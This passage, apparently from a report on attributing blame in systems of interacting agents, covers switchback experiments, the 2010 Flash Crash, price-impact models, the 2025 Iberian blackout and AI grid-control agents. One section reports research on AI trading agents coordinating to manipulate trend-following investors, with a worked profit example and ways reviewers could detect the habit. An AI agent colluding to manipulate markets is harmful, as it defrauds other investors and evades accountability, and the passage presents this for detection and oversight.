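The tests used a ride-sharing simulator with 100 blocks of 4,000 seconds. The new policy was stricter about when to offer shared rides. The table gives results from 100 simulated experiments. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

| Analysis | Bias | Standard error | Mean squared error | Coverage |
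|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burn-in | 2.64 | 2.60 | 13.65 | 78% |
| First 800 seconds discarded | 0.56 | 2.69 | 7.46 | 92% |
| First 1,600 seconds discarded | 0.16 | 2.88 | 8.26 | 90% |
| First 800 seconds, with correction | 0.40 | 2.75 | 7.66 | 92% |

The burn-in nearly halved the mean squared error. Doubling its length reduced the bias further but left less data, so the overall error rose slightly. In another simulation, where effects faded slowly, none of the intervals from the analysis without a burn-in contained the true effect.

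Hu and Wager based the block length on how long rides last, the kind of practical knowledge most companies have. They chose the burn-in by increasing it until the estimate stopped changing. Anyone who does this should use data from an earlier experiment, because choosing the burn-in and estimating the effect from the same data can make the confidence intervals invalid.

### Newer designs

Regular switching between policies can coincide with regular changes in demand. If a platform alternates between two policies every hour, the hour from eight to nine in the morning gets the same policy every day, and the morning peak looks like an effect of that policy. Tossing a coin for each block prevents this, but switches still happen only at fixed times. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (Hu, 2026) proposes drawing the length of each treatment period at random instead. Early switches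 are rare, so most periods outlast the carryover from the previous policy, and after that point a switch becomes much more likely. For long experiments, this reduces the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32% compared with the standard design, about as much as running the standard design 50% longer would. The design requires an upper limit on how long carryover lasts.

Companies often overestimate how much data a switchback provides. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a platform that tests a higher fare on 20,000 ride requests, divided into 20 blocks of 1,000. Since the platform picks the fare at random once per block, it makes only 20 independent assignments. With so few, the usual confidence interval formulas can be misleading.

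Their test compares the observed difference with the differences that other coin tosses would have produced if the fare had no effect. To allow for carryover, it groups the blocks into sections in advance, keeps only sections with the same fare throughout, and discards the beginning of each. If carryover lasts 1,200 requests, each section needs two blocks, and on average only five of the ten sections will have a single fare. Five sections allow 32 possible assignments. A two-sided test that treats both fares alike therefore cannot give a p-value below 2/32, or about 6%, so even a huge effect would not be significant at the 5% level.

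Liu and Zhong also provide tests for carryover. They test the shortest possible duration first, then longer ones until they reach one they cannot rule out, which gives a lower limit on how long carryover lasts. A short experiment may fail to detect longer carryover, so a negative result does not prove that a short burn-in is enough. Another test checks for anticipation, as when riders reject a fare because the platform has announced a lower one for the next block.

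A company with many products or cities can switch each one at different times. In *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025) treat a fixed share of products each day and give every product the same number of treated days. They tested this on sales data for 10,000 products over 14 days, adding a simulated effect of 0.2 on the day of treatment and another 0.2 on the following day. An analysis that ignored carryover missed almost exactly the second 0.2, because yesterday's treatment is nearly unrelated to today's and its effect therefore raises the treated and untreated averages equally.

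Comparing only days that followed a day with the same treatment reduced the average error to 0.014. This analysis failed to detect the effect in 7% of simulated experiments, compared with 67% when each product kept one treatment throughout. The design assumes that treating one product does not affect sales of another, so it would be just as misleading as an ordinary test in the market with 100 buyers.

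*Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) describes a similar approach for regions or cities. Before each period, the method uses the results so far to assign treatment so that the treated and untreated regions are as similar as possible. To deal with carryover, it compares regions whose treatment has not recently changed. It is suitable when carryover is short and regions do not affect one another.

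### Choosing between the methods

Logs are the natural starting point after an incident because they already exist and analyzing them doesn't require running a suspect policy again. Live experiments give stronger evidence when the main doubt is about conditions the logs don't record or how other people and agents react.

| Method | Prefer it when | Abandon it when |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for whole runs | Runs contain few decisions and the log includes the probability of each action | A few runs carry most of the weight, or the average weight is far from 1 |
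| Weights for states | Runs are long and the records describe the state fully | Important conditions are missing, or the system never settles |
| Backtest | The agent is too small to influence the recorded data | Customers, prices or other agents would have reacted |
| Ordinary A/B test | Units do not share customers, budgets or equipment | One group's gain can be the other group's loss |
| Split market | Budgets and customers divide into two large, similar markets | The system cannot be divided, as with a single power grid |
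| Switchback | Effects appear and fade well within one block | Effects take weeks, switching disturbs people, or only a few blocks are possible |

In LinkedIn's results, a switchback would have only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that the split-market test would detect 80% of the time, which is no better than the rate of false alarms. Some of LinkedIn's changes take a week to have their full effect, so each block would have to last at least a week. Bright and colleagues give the example of a new user interface that people dislike at first and later prefer. A switchback would keep returning them to the old one before they got used to the new one. A similar problem arises when an agent keeps learning during the experiment, because what it learns under one policy carries over into the blocks with the other.

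The result of any experiment also depends on when it took place. Hu and Wager point out that a switchback experiment run in December measures the effect under that December's weather and holidays, and that applying the result to July requires further assumptions.

Most live experiments can't detect changes in the risk of rare disasters. If a policy raises the chance of an outage from 1% to 4% a day, a switchback with one-day blocks needs about 420 days under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even without carryover. The experiment would take more than two years and cause about 13 additional outages.

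## Trading agents and market crashes

Market crashes are too rare for live experiments and can't be rerun, so a reviewer has to work from the records of a single event. Even very good records may not settle its cause. The best-studied example is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices dropped 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The programs involved were simple algorithms by today's standards, not AI agents, but they reacted to one another's trades as AI agents do, so the case raises the same attribution problems.

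### The official account

The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces its summary. Worries about European debt had unsettled the market all day. The main instrument was the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Standing offers to buy it were worth nearly $6 billion in the early morning but only $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

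At 2:32, a mutual fund company, which journalists identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion as a hedge. It used a program whose only rule was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, the company had used several methods that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the program finished in about 20 minutes.

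| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling, and high-frequency traders, whose computers trade very fast, buy about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | These traders sell about 2,000 contracts again, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
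| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices soon recover |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |

The 9% rule created a feedback loop. Heavy trading among the high-frequency traders raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. Under such a rule, 27,000 contracts of extra volume raise the selling target by about 2,400, even if hardly anyone wants to hold more contracts.

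The report treats the sale as the trigger but not the only cause. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concludes that "there was no one culprit". The report's criticism of the 9% rule also implies a comparison with a more careful sale of the same order, rather than with no sale.

The amount of selling cannot explain the price by itself. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in the six minutes after it, when prices were rising. It sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, and prices moved differently because other traders were behaving differently.

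### Rival explanations

Many people accused high-frequency traders of failing to buy when the market needed buyers. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined E-mini trades from May 6 and the three days before, using records of which account made each trade. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, which is small compared with a sale of 75,000. The relationship between their buying and the price did not change significantly while prices fell.

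Comparing these traders' behavior during the crash with their behavior on calmer days provides evidence that no change in their behavior caused the crash, although 13 minutes of data could easily hide a modest change. The comparison does not show what would have happened if they had been absent or had kept the 2,000 contracts they sold. Unchanged behavior can still be a cause, like the ordering rule in the shop. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusions, because prices and traders' holdings influence each other. Their study also does not independently support the official report, which relied partly on an early version of it.

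*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) looks instead at the links between markets. Arbitrageurs buy an asset where it is cheap and sell a similar one where it is expensive, which keeps the two prices close and spreads selling pressure over both markets. Using snapshots of standing orders every 25 milliseconds and Waddell & Reed's own trading data, Menkveld and Yueshen found that the E-mini's price diverged from that of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, at about 2:44:27. From then on, Waddell & Reed depended on buyers in the E-mini market alone.

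In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that the E-mini was more than 1% cheaper than the fund at the worst point. He estimates that the broken link between the markets cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and he calls the seller a victim of the crash. His estimate implicitly compares the actual sale with the same sale made while the markets were still connected.

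Menkveld and Yueshen call their own evidence "suggestive", and the timing leaves room for doubt. *The Flash Crash*, by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), dates the start of the steep fall to about 2:42, more than two minutes before the fund's price diverged from the E-mini's. The broken link could therefore explain the deepest part of the fall but not its beginning, and the fall may have broken the link by pushing arbitrageurs up to their risk limits. Using another measure of the link, Aldrich and colleagues also found that orders for the fund kept responding to E-mini price changes within about eight milliseconds until the pause, and only then stopped responding for several minutes.

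In 2015, prosecutors added another possible cause. CAIA's *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015) describes the London arrest of Navinder Sarao, whom the CFTC accused of manipulating the E-mini market by spoofing. Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea does not show that he caused the crash.

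To test whether such orders move prices, Aldrich and colleagues examined every change to the ten best price levels on each side of the E-mini market, recorded to the millisecond. According to the criminal complaint, Sarao's program typically added 2,400 contracts of sell orders some way above the current price. On 34 sample days, an addition of this size lowered the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). In the crash, the price fell about 500 basis points. Orders were similarly lopsided on some days in late April and early May without a crash, so the imbalance was not enough to cause one by itself.

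They conclude that the spoofing was probably not a but-for cause, and that if it was, nobody could have foreseen the effect. But the 0.0135 figure is an average over mostly ordinary days. On May 6, some unknown program might have reacted to the distant orders and set off further withdrawals, and they accept that nobody can now disprove this. They add that any of millions of actions might have set off the fall in a market that fragile. As with the trivial message and the outage, an action can cause the outcome in a single run without making that outcome any more likely in general.

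Aldrich and colleagues found the official account consistent with the data. They also built a simulation in which a large sale in an unsettled market produces a similar crash, but they note that other explanations would fit as well.

The three explanations are more compatible than they first appear because each changes a different condition. The counterfactual in the official report is a more careful sale, in Menkveld and Yueshen it is connected markets, and in the prosecutors' theory it is a day without spoofing. The way the sale was carried out, the disconnected markets and the spoofing could all have been but-for causes of the same crash. Better records would narrow the disagreement. The trade data identify the trading accounts but leave out orders that never led to a trade, while the order data include those orders but not who placed them. Even with complete records, an investigator would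 need the other trading programs themselves to determine how they would have reacted to different prices.

### How far one order moves the price

Price impact is the change in price that an order causes. A common estimate is the square-root rule:

price change = σ·√(Q/V)

Here σ is the daily volatility (the standard deviation of daily returns), Q is the size of the order, and V is the normal daily trading volume. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) gives the example of an order for 25% of a day's volume in a share with 2% volatility. The expected price change is 2% × √0.25 = 1%.

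An order's effect on the price depends on the state of the market and on other orders. If volatility doubles and volume halves, the same order is expected to move the price by 4% × √0.5, or 2.8%. If two agents each sell half of the original amount, either sale alone would lower the price by 0.71%, but together they lower it by 1%. Removing one sale therefore restores only 0.29%, and neither 0.71% nor 0.29% is the uniquely correct effect of one agent's sale.

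The rule is an average over many past orders, so it includes the way other traders usually react. Some buy because the price has dropped, while others sell because they suspect the seller knows something. If most buyers withdraw, as they did on May 6, the average no longer applies. Using the day's actual volume would make the estimate worse, because volume rose sharply during the crash. Higher volume lowers the predicted impact, even though standing offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level.

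The table shows how much of the E-mini's 5.12% fall different models attribute to the sale of 75,000 contracts. All figures come from Kyle and Obizhaeva except the last, which applies a multiplier they suggest.

| Model | Predicted fall |
|---|---|
| Selling 1% of the market's value lowers prices by 1% | 0.03% |
| Two versions of the square-root rule | 0.13% and 0.16% |
| Their own model, in which impact grows in proportion to the order | 0.61% |
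| The same model, assuming higher volatility or less connected markets | 0.76% to 2.91% |
| The 0.61% multiplied by 15 for the speed of the sale | 9.2% |

The multiplier reflects how long similar orders had taken, which was five or six hours, or about fifteen times as long. It assumes that the temporary part of the impact grows in proportion to the speed of selling. A reviewer could therefore cite a respectable model to attribute either 3% of the fall or all of it to the sale.

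The choice between the square-root rule and the proportional model matters most, and the evidence on which is better is mixed. Kyle and Obizhaeva fitted their model to about 400,000 orders for individual US shares from 2001 to 2005. The square-root rule describes individual shares somewhat better overall, but the proportional model is slightly better for the largest 1% of orders in the most active shares. Those orders are the most similar to the 2010 sale, but they were much smaller, and traders carried them out at a careful pace.

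### Telling skill from luck

A reviewer may also have to judge whether an agent's profits or losses reflect its policy or chance. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. An agent that beats the safe investment by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.

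The t-statistic is the number of standard errors by which an average differs from zero, and a value of about 2 is the conventional threshold for ruling out luck. If returns in different years are independent,

t = annual Sharpe ratio × √years

An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years, on average, to reach a t-statistic of 2. Its actual results will vary around that average, so it has only about an even chance of passing the threshold by then.

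| True Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

Measuring returns daily instead of yearly does not shorten the time needed to tell a skilled trading agent from a lucky one. With 250 trading days a year, an agent with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has an average daily gain of 0.063 standard deviations. If its daily returns follow a bell curve, it loses money on about 47% of days, so one bad day is almost no evidence of a bad policy.

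Four years is also longer than most companies will run the same version of an AI model. If the model changes every few months, the record mixes several policies, and none of them has enough data of its own.

Choosing the best performer from a large group makes luck look like skill. Among 100 independent agents with no skill, there is a 90% chance that at least one has a t-statistic above 2. The problem is worse with backtests, because a developer can try thousands of strategies on the same historical prices. The formula can also mislead when losses are rare but very large. For example, an agent that earns a little every month by insuring others against a crash will have an excellent record until a crash occurs.

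### When agents profit together

Positive-feedback investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research by the finance professors Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate such investors. If this coordination led to a crash, there may be no single trade to blame. The research describes a possibility and is not evidence that such coordination caused any actual crash.

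A hypothetical example shows why. An asset is worth $100, and each unit bought or sold moves the price by $1. Trend followers buy five units whenever the price has risen by at least $2. Agents A and B buy one unit each, at $101 and $102. The trend followers then push the price to $107, and the agents sell at $106 and $105, for a joint profit of $8. The trend followers still hold their five units, for which they paid up to $107 each.

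Each agent's purchase passes the but-for test, since one purchase alone would not have attracted the trend followers. But each was also an ordinary small order at the market price. If a third agent had also bought, none of the three purchases would have passed the test, much as with two of the three sellers in the earlier example.

A reviewer will learn more from the agents' policies than from any one order. If A alone had bought, it would have paid $101, sold at $100 and lost money. The purchase made sense only if another agent was likely to buy too. Two agents that had both received good news about the asset would also buy at the same time, but each purchase would be worthwhile even if the other agent didn't buy. The reviewer can therefore use repeated partial replays to check whether an agent habitually makes purchases that lose money unless others buy too.

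Even a clear pattern does not prove that anyone planned it. The agents might have learned the same habit separately because it was profitable during training. Trading records also cannot show whether the agents' owners knew about the habit or should have known.

### Controls that work without a known cause

Some decisions require attribution. A regulator that brings a manipulation case has to show who placed the orders and what the orders were meant to do. An investor who claims compensation also has to show how the orders changed the price, which requires estimating what the price would have been without them. Cases against the owners of AI agents will be harder to prove where the law requires intent and no person chose the agent's strategy.

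Controls that limit damage during trading usually respond to a measurement, so nobody has to identify the cause first. For example, the CME mechanism that paused trading on May 6 takes effect when a chain of automatic buy or sell orders would otherwise move the E-mini by more than six index points, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. During the pause, traders can place, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place until an auction sets a new starting price.

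After the crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a similar control, called a circuit breaker, for individual shares. Trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price changed by 10% within five minutes. The SEC approved this for the S&P 500 shares on June 10, 2010, months before its staff finished explaining the crash. In 2013, US exchanges began to replace these pauses with price bands that block trades too far from recent prices.

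The exchanges also applied a fixed rule to the most extreme trades, cancelling more than 20,000 at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m., regardless of who had caused them. This rule is quick but arbitrary near the threshold, because someone who sold at 59% below the earlier price got nothing back. MarketWatch reports that many traders also complained that the process was not transparent, and that uncertainty about cancellations can make them less willing to trade.

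Other controls apply to a single firm or agent. An order limit blocks orders that are too large, too frequent or too far from the current price. A price limit on Waddell & Reed's program would have stopped the sale once the market had fallen by a chosen amount, whatever the cause. A kill switch cancels an agent's open orders and prevents new ones. It should not automatically sell everything the agent holds, since that could add to the selling in a falling market.

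Regulators have made several of these controls compulsory for automated trading, whether or not it uses AI. A US rule from 2010 requires brokers to check orders against preset limits before the orders reach an exchange. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch.

Rules about conduct can also be enforced without proving an effect on prices. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* describes proposals after 2010 to treat the disorderly execution of large orders as a disruptive practice, and to make firms show that they had examined how their algorithms would behave in very volatile markets. A supervisor could enforce either rule before anything went wrong. An examination of an AI agent should include other agents that react to its trades, because recorded prices do not change in response to what the agent does.

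Controls can also make a crash worse because they are part of the feedback loop. On May 6, many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had systems that automatically paused trading after large price moves. Each pause made sense for the firm, but so many firms paused at about the same time that buyers disappeared. Some shares then sold for a penny, the price of placeholder bids that nobody had expected to be filled.

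It is also uncertain whether the CME's pause ended the crash. Prices began to recover almost immediately afterwards, but Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause. Reports of trades in the SPY fund had been arriving later and later, and once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label them as late. The recovery started at about that time, perhaps because traders could trust the data again. They call this explanation preliminary, and the pause may still have been necessary for the recovery.

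The effect of a pause is easier to establish over many pauses than in one crash. The CME's pauses lasted between 5 and 20 seconds, depending on the contract. An exchange could choose each pause's length at random within that range, then compare how prices behave afterwards. Large crashes would still be too rare to study this way, but smaller disturbances would show whether a longer pause brings buyers back.

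## Grid control and blackouts

Electricity follows known physical laws, so investigators can simulate a blackout with one condition changed and trust the result more than they could for a market crash. The blackout that cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, shows how far such simulations can help. It involved automatic protections, human operators and power plants rather than AI agents, but these reacted to one another as agents in a shared system do. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its expert panel's final report on March 20, 2026.

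### Ninety seconds

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through the grid, and equipment disconnects itself if the voltage gets too high. Reactive power is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work, and the voltage rises if equipment absorbs too little of it.

Twice in the half hour before the blackout, power and frequency began to swing back and forth. Spanish and French operators calmed these oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. As a side effect, the lines carried less power, which raises the voltage. The table combines timings from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

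| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output | about 500 MW |
| | Smaller wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| | Local grids draw more power, partly because rooftop solar panels switch off | about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, along with the plants behind it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
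| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses | |

The disconnections raised the voltage, which caused more disconnections. Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 units at 50 MW, and the voltage would rise. If the plant disconnected, it would absorb none, and the voltage would rise further, until the next plant's protection disconnected that plant too. A plant that controlled voltage would have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose, which would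 have weakened this feedback.

The automatic defense plans worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They disconnect customers when there is too little generation, but the problem here was high voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a study by an American research institute, warns that disconnecting customers can make an overvoltage worse.

### Why the first trip explains little

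The first large disconnection, or "trip", happened near Granada, which makes it an obvious candidate for the cause. But the voltage had already been rising for almost a minute, and another 19 seconds passed before the next large trip. The loss was also small. Spanish rules require the grid to withstand a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, more than eight times what was lost at Granada (Rouco, 2026, *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*).

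Similar trips had happened before without a blackout. According to testimony in Spain's Congress of Deputies, high voltage disconnected several plants on April 22. Some of the same plants were among the first to disconnect on April 28, when the grid was in a different state.

The Granada trip might still pass the but-for test, because without it operators would have had a little more time to lower the voltage. But the voltage was rising and many plants were set to disconnect at similar levels, so another trip could have started the same cascade seconds later. Knowing whether the Granada trip passes the test would do little to help prevent the next blackout, since a grid that a single 355 MW trip can bring down will eventually have one.

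### How the panel reached its findings

The panel had 49 members from grid operators and regulators. The experts who led it came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect, but its members included the Spanish and Portuguese operators and regulators, whose own decisions were under review. The panel established the facts in an October 2025 report before it analyzed the causes.

The panel used measurements to compare what equipment did with what the rules required. Several large conventional plants, which were supposed to help control the voltage, reached their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten of the trips did not comply with the applicable requirements.

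The panel also tested interventions by simulating the event under different conditions. Larger reserves of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the energy stored in heavy rotating generators, would not have helped. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that the Spanish and Portuguese grids would have lost synchronisation with the rest of Europe "even with significantly higher inertia values". Many commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, since solar panels provide none.

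Instead of naming one root cause, the panel drew a tree of interacting factors. Besides the fixed power factor and the weak performance of conventional plants, it includes these:

- Operators switched shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was briefly low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.
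- Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Some Spanish plants only had to stay connected up to 435 kV, which left no margin at all.
- Many plants had protection settings that were stricter than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief voltage spike to pass.

According to Power Magazine, none of the factors would have caused the collapse alone. Even so, correcting just one of them might not have prevented it. If the reactors had been automatic, for example, badly set protections might still have disconnected enough plants to start the cascade. The tree also doesn't show how much each factor contributed, so nobody can use it to divide the costs of the blackout. ENTSO-E leaves liability to the national authorities.

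### What the records could not explain

The panel could not determine why some plants disconnected before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings. Many events happened too close together for the panel to order them using the available clocks. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that its sequence may be missing some trips. Even the claim that Granada came first therefore depends on which equipment produced good records.

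The largest gap in the data concerned small solar installations. According to pv magazine, local grid companies had no production data for generators below 1 MW, and the panel relied on combined figures that two inverter manufacturers provided voluntarily. An inverter converts a solar installation's current into the form the grid uses and controls when the installation disconnects. The panel could show that rooftop systems switched off as the voltage rose, but it could only estimate how much generation was lost this way.

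In reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain in *Final blackout report by European operators*, the engineer Miguel de Simón Martín points out that the operators' report also does not explain why conventional plants fell short of their targets, and that the exact role of the oscillations remains unclear. His colleague José Luis Domínguez-García notes that the panel used simulations to fill in missing data. This is reasonable, but the simulated values are not independent evidence that the simulations are right.

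An investigator of the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal who looked only for violations of official thresholds would have missed both the high voltage and the earlier oscillations. According to the extract in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for only 16 seconds, and Europe's incident scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds. None of the earlier oscillations met the scale's criteria either.

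### Three accounts of the blame

The Spanish government published its account seven weeks after the blackout. Its main criticism was that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had not scheduled a suitable mix of plants to control the voltage (Flin, 2025, *Spanish government reports on cause of Iberian blackout*). The government also blamed the plants. Balkan Green Energy News reports that some produced reactive power when they should have absorbed it, and some disconnected before the voltage had passed the legal limits.

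Red Eléctrica replied a day later in *The SO presents its report* (2025), arguing that its planning was appropriate, that some generation disconnected incorrectly, and that other plants broke the voltage control rules. When it calculated how many plants it needed, it had assumed that all of them would follow those rules.

The generating companies blamed the planning. Endesa and Iberdrola paid for a study by Rouco and two colleagues at Comillas university. They reconstructed the state of the grid at 12:30 and calculated how much renewable generation in the southwest could disconnect before the voltage became uncontrollable. The table gives their results for one substation near Seville.

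| Condition | Generation that could disconnect |
|---|---|
| As it was at 12:30 | 1,268 MW |
| With the plants scheduled two days later, including five gas-fired units in Andalusia | 2,758 MW |
| Without the operator's switching of lines and reactors after 12:00 | 2,964 MW |

The three large trips totaled 2,010 MW, which is more than the first figure and less than the other two. Rouco concludes that the lack of conventional plants able to control voltage in the south and center "was the cause of the blackout". His results do not support singling out the lack of such plants, because undoing the switching increased the margin even more. The calculation for undoing the switching is also incomplete. Operators had reconnected the lines to calm the oscillations, and the calculation leaves out how the oscillations might have developed if the lines had stayed disconnected.

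Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. Red Eléctrica compares the day with one on which every plant complied with the rules, and the generators compare it with one on which more plants were running. Both comparisons can be correct, as with the rival explanations of the Flash Crash. The panel's measurements support Red Eléctrica's complaint that plants underperformed, and its simulations support the generators' view that a larger reserve could have prevented the cascade. The plants' poor record also weakens Red Eléctrica's defense, because an operator that sees plants repeatedly miss their targets has reason to schedule more.

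Neither side wrote the rules on voltage control. UKERC notes that Spain did not require renewable plants to control voltage, although they could, and that Red Eléctrica had asked to change this and was waiting for the regulator's approval. Comparing the actual day with one on which the regulator had already approved the change would assign part of the responsibility to the regulator.

Outsiders can check little of this. The Spanish government's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025) reports that 67 companies were asked for permission to publish their data, and only one gave it without conditions. Rouco acknowledges that nobody could have produced his study from public information. The generators' association's consultants, including INESC TEC (2025), complained that only Red Eléctrica had the data they still needed. Each party could test the others' conduct in a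 simulation, but had a reason to be selective about which conditions it changed.

### Why simulation works better here than in markets

Simulating a grid takes less guesswork than simulating a market, where the modeler has to guess how traders would respond to a different price. The flows in a grid follow from equations that engineers have used for decades, and a protective relay, the device that triggers a disconnection, responds to a measured voltage according to a fixed threshold and delay. Investigators can also check the simulation against detailed measurements from the real event. EPRI, whose review Endesa and Iberdrola also paid for, had measurements from 74 points in the Spanish grid, starting an hour and a half before the collapse.

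*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) uses such a model to calculate how any possible event, such as a plant disconnecting or an operator switching a line, would affect the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the time in which the relay could react. In tests on four standard model grids and a larger one that reproduced the mechanism of the Spanish cascade, the method flagged every event that triggered another trip within that time. It never declared a plant safe that then tripped. The researchers knew the relay settings in these tests.

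In Spain, many settings differed from the rules. Suppose a simulation assumes that a plant stays connected up to 440 kV, but someone has set its relay to 430 kV. At 435 kV, the simulated plant keeps absorbing reactive power while the real one disconnects, and from then on the two cascades differ. A voltage error of 1 kV can therefore decide the outcome near such a threshold, even if it would be harmless elsewhere. Small solar systems add thousands of unknown settings. Human decisions are no easier to simulate here than in a market, and EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. If the voltage had been different at noon, the operators would probably have switched different equipment.

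### AI agents that operate grids

Researchers test most AI agents for grid control in simulators. A common task is topology control, in which the agent changes how lines connect at substations to steer power away from overloaded lines. The main test is Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE started with partners. At each step, the agent sees the state of the grid, acts, and sees the result.

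Early agents learned by trial and error. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) adapts the planning method of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), a language model chooses actions together with a safety-trained policy. Language-model agents have also begun to do engineers' desk work. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026) uses them for the studies that precede a new plant's connection to the grid. A mistake in such a study could go unnoticed for years, until unusual grid conditions expose it.

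Results in the competitions are promising but incomplete. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that learned controllers still fail in a significant share of scenarios, though it relies on a 2022 analysis. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) says that such controllers do well on the benchmarks but face a separate obstacle, because human operators must be able to audit their recommendations.

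The Iberian blackout points to another weakness of these tests. They mainly measure how close each line is to its limit, and the agent's main job is to prevent overloads. In Spain the lines were lightly loaded, which helped push the voltage up, so the grid would have looked safe by that measure. The tests also focus on the steady state that the grid reaches after an action, while the last three large trips in Spain happened within 20 seconds. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would avoid an overvoltage cascade. One remedy would be to run a check like the one in *The Iberian Blackout* on every switching action before the agent carries it out.

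### Recommendations that also apply to agents

The panel addressed its recommendations to grid operators, power companies and regulators, but several would also help people who oversee AI agents on a grid.

It recommends that grid operators verify plants' protection settings and monitor in real time how much reactive power they have in reserve. It also recommends investigating every unexpected disconnection, even on days when nothing else goes wrong. Investigating the trips of April 22 could have identified vulnerable plants six days before the blackout. For an AI agent, the equivalent settings are its limits, instructions and model version. Without knowing them, an operator cannot predict when the agent will act, and an investigator cannot simulate it afterwards.

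Damping means making disturbances die out. The panel recommends monitoring oscillations better across Europe and having plants counteract voltage changes instead of following their own output. An agent's actions can each look sensible and still make the swings grow through overcorrection, as in the warehouse example. A test should therefore disturb the simulated grid and check that the swings shrink with the agent in control alongside any other controllers that will react to it.

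The panel also wants to smooth rapid changes in output. Spanish plants often change output at the same moment because they follow the same market schedule. According to pv magazine, Red Eléctrica warned regulators months after the blackout that abrupt schedule changes were still causing sudden voltage swings. AI agents could make this worse. Suppose 200 agents each manage a 5 MW solar plant and all stop production the moment the price drops below zero. Together they remove 1,000 MW within seconds, although each controls only 0.5% of it. If a blackout followed, probably none of them would count as a cause under the but-for test. Requiring each agent to wait a random time of up to ten minutes would spread the change out to about 100 MW a minute, without anyone having to decide which agent was to blame.

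## Cloud outages and incidents with AI agents

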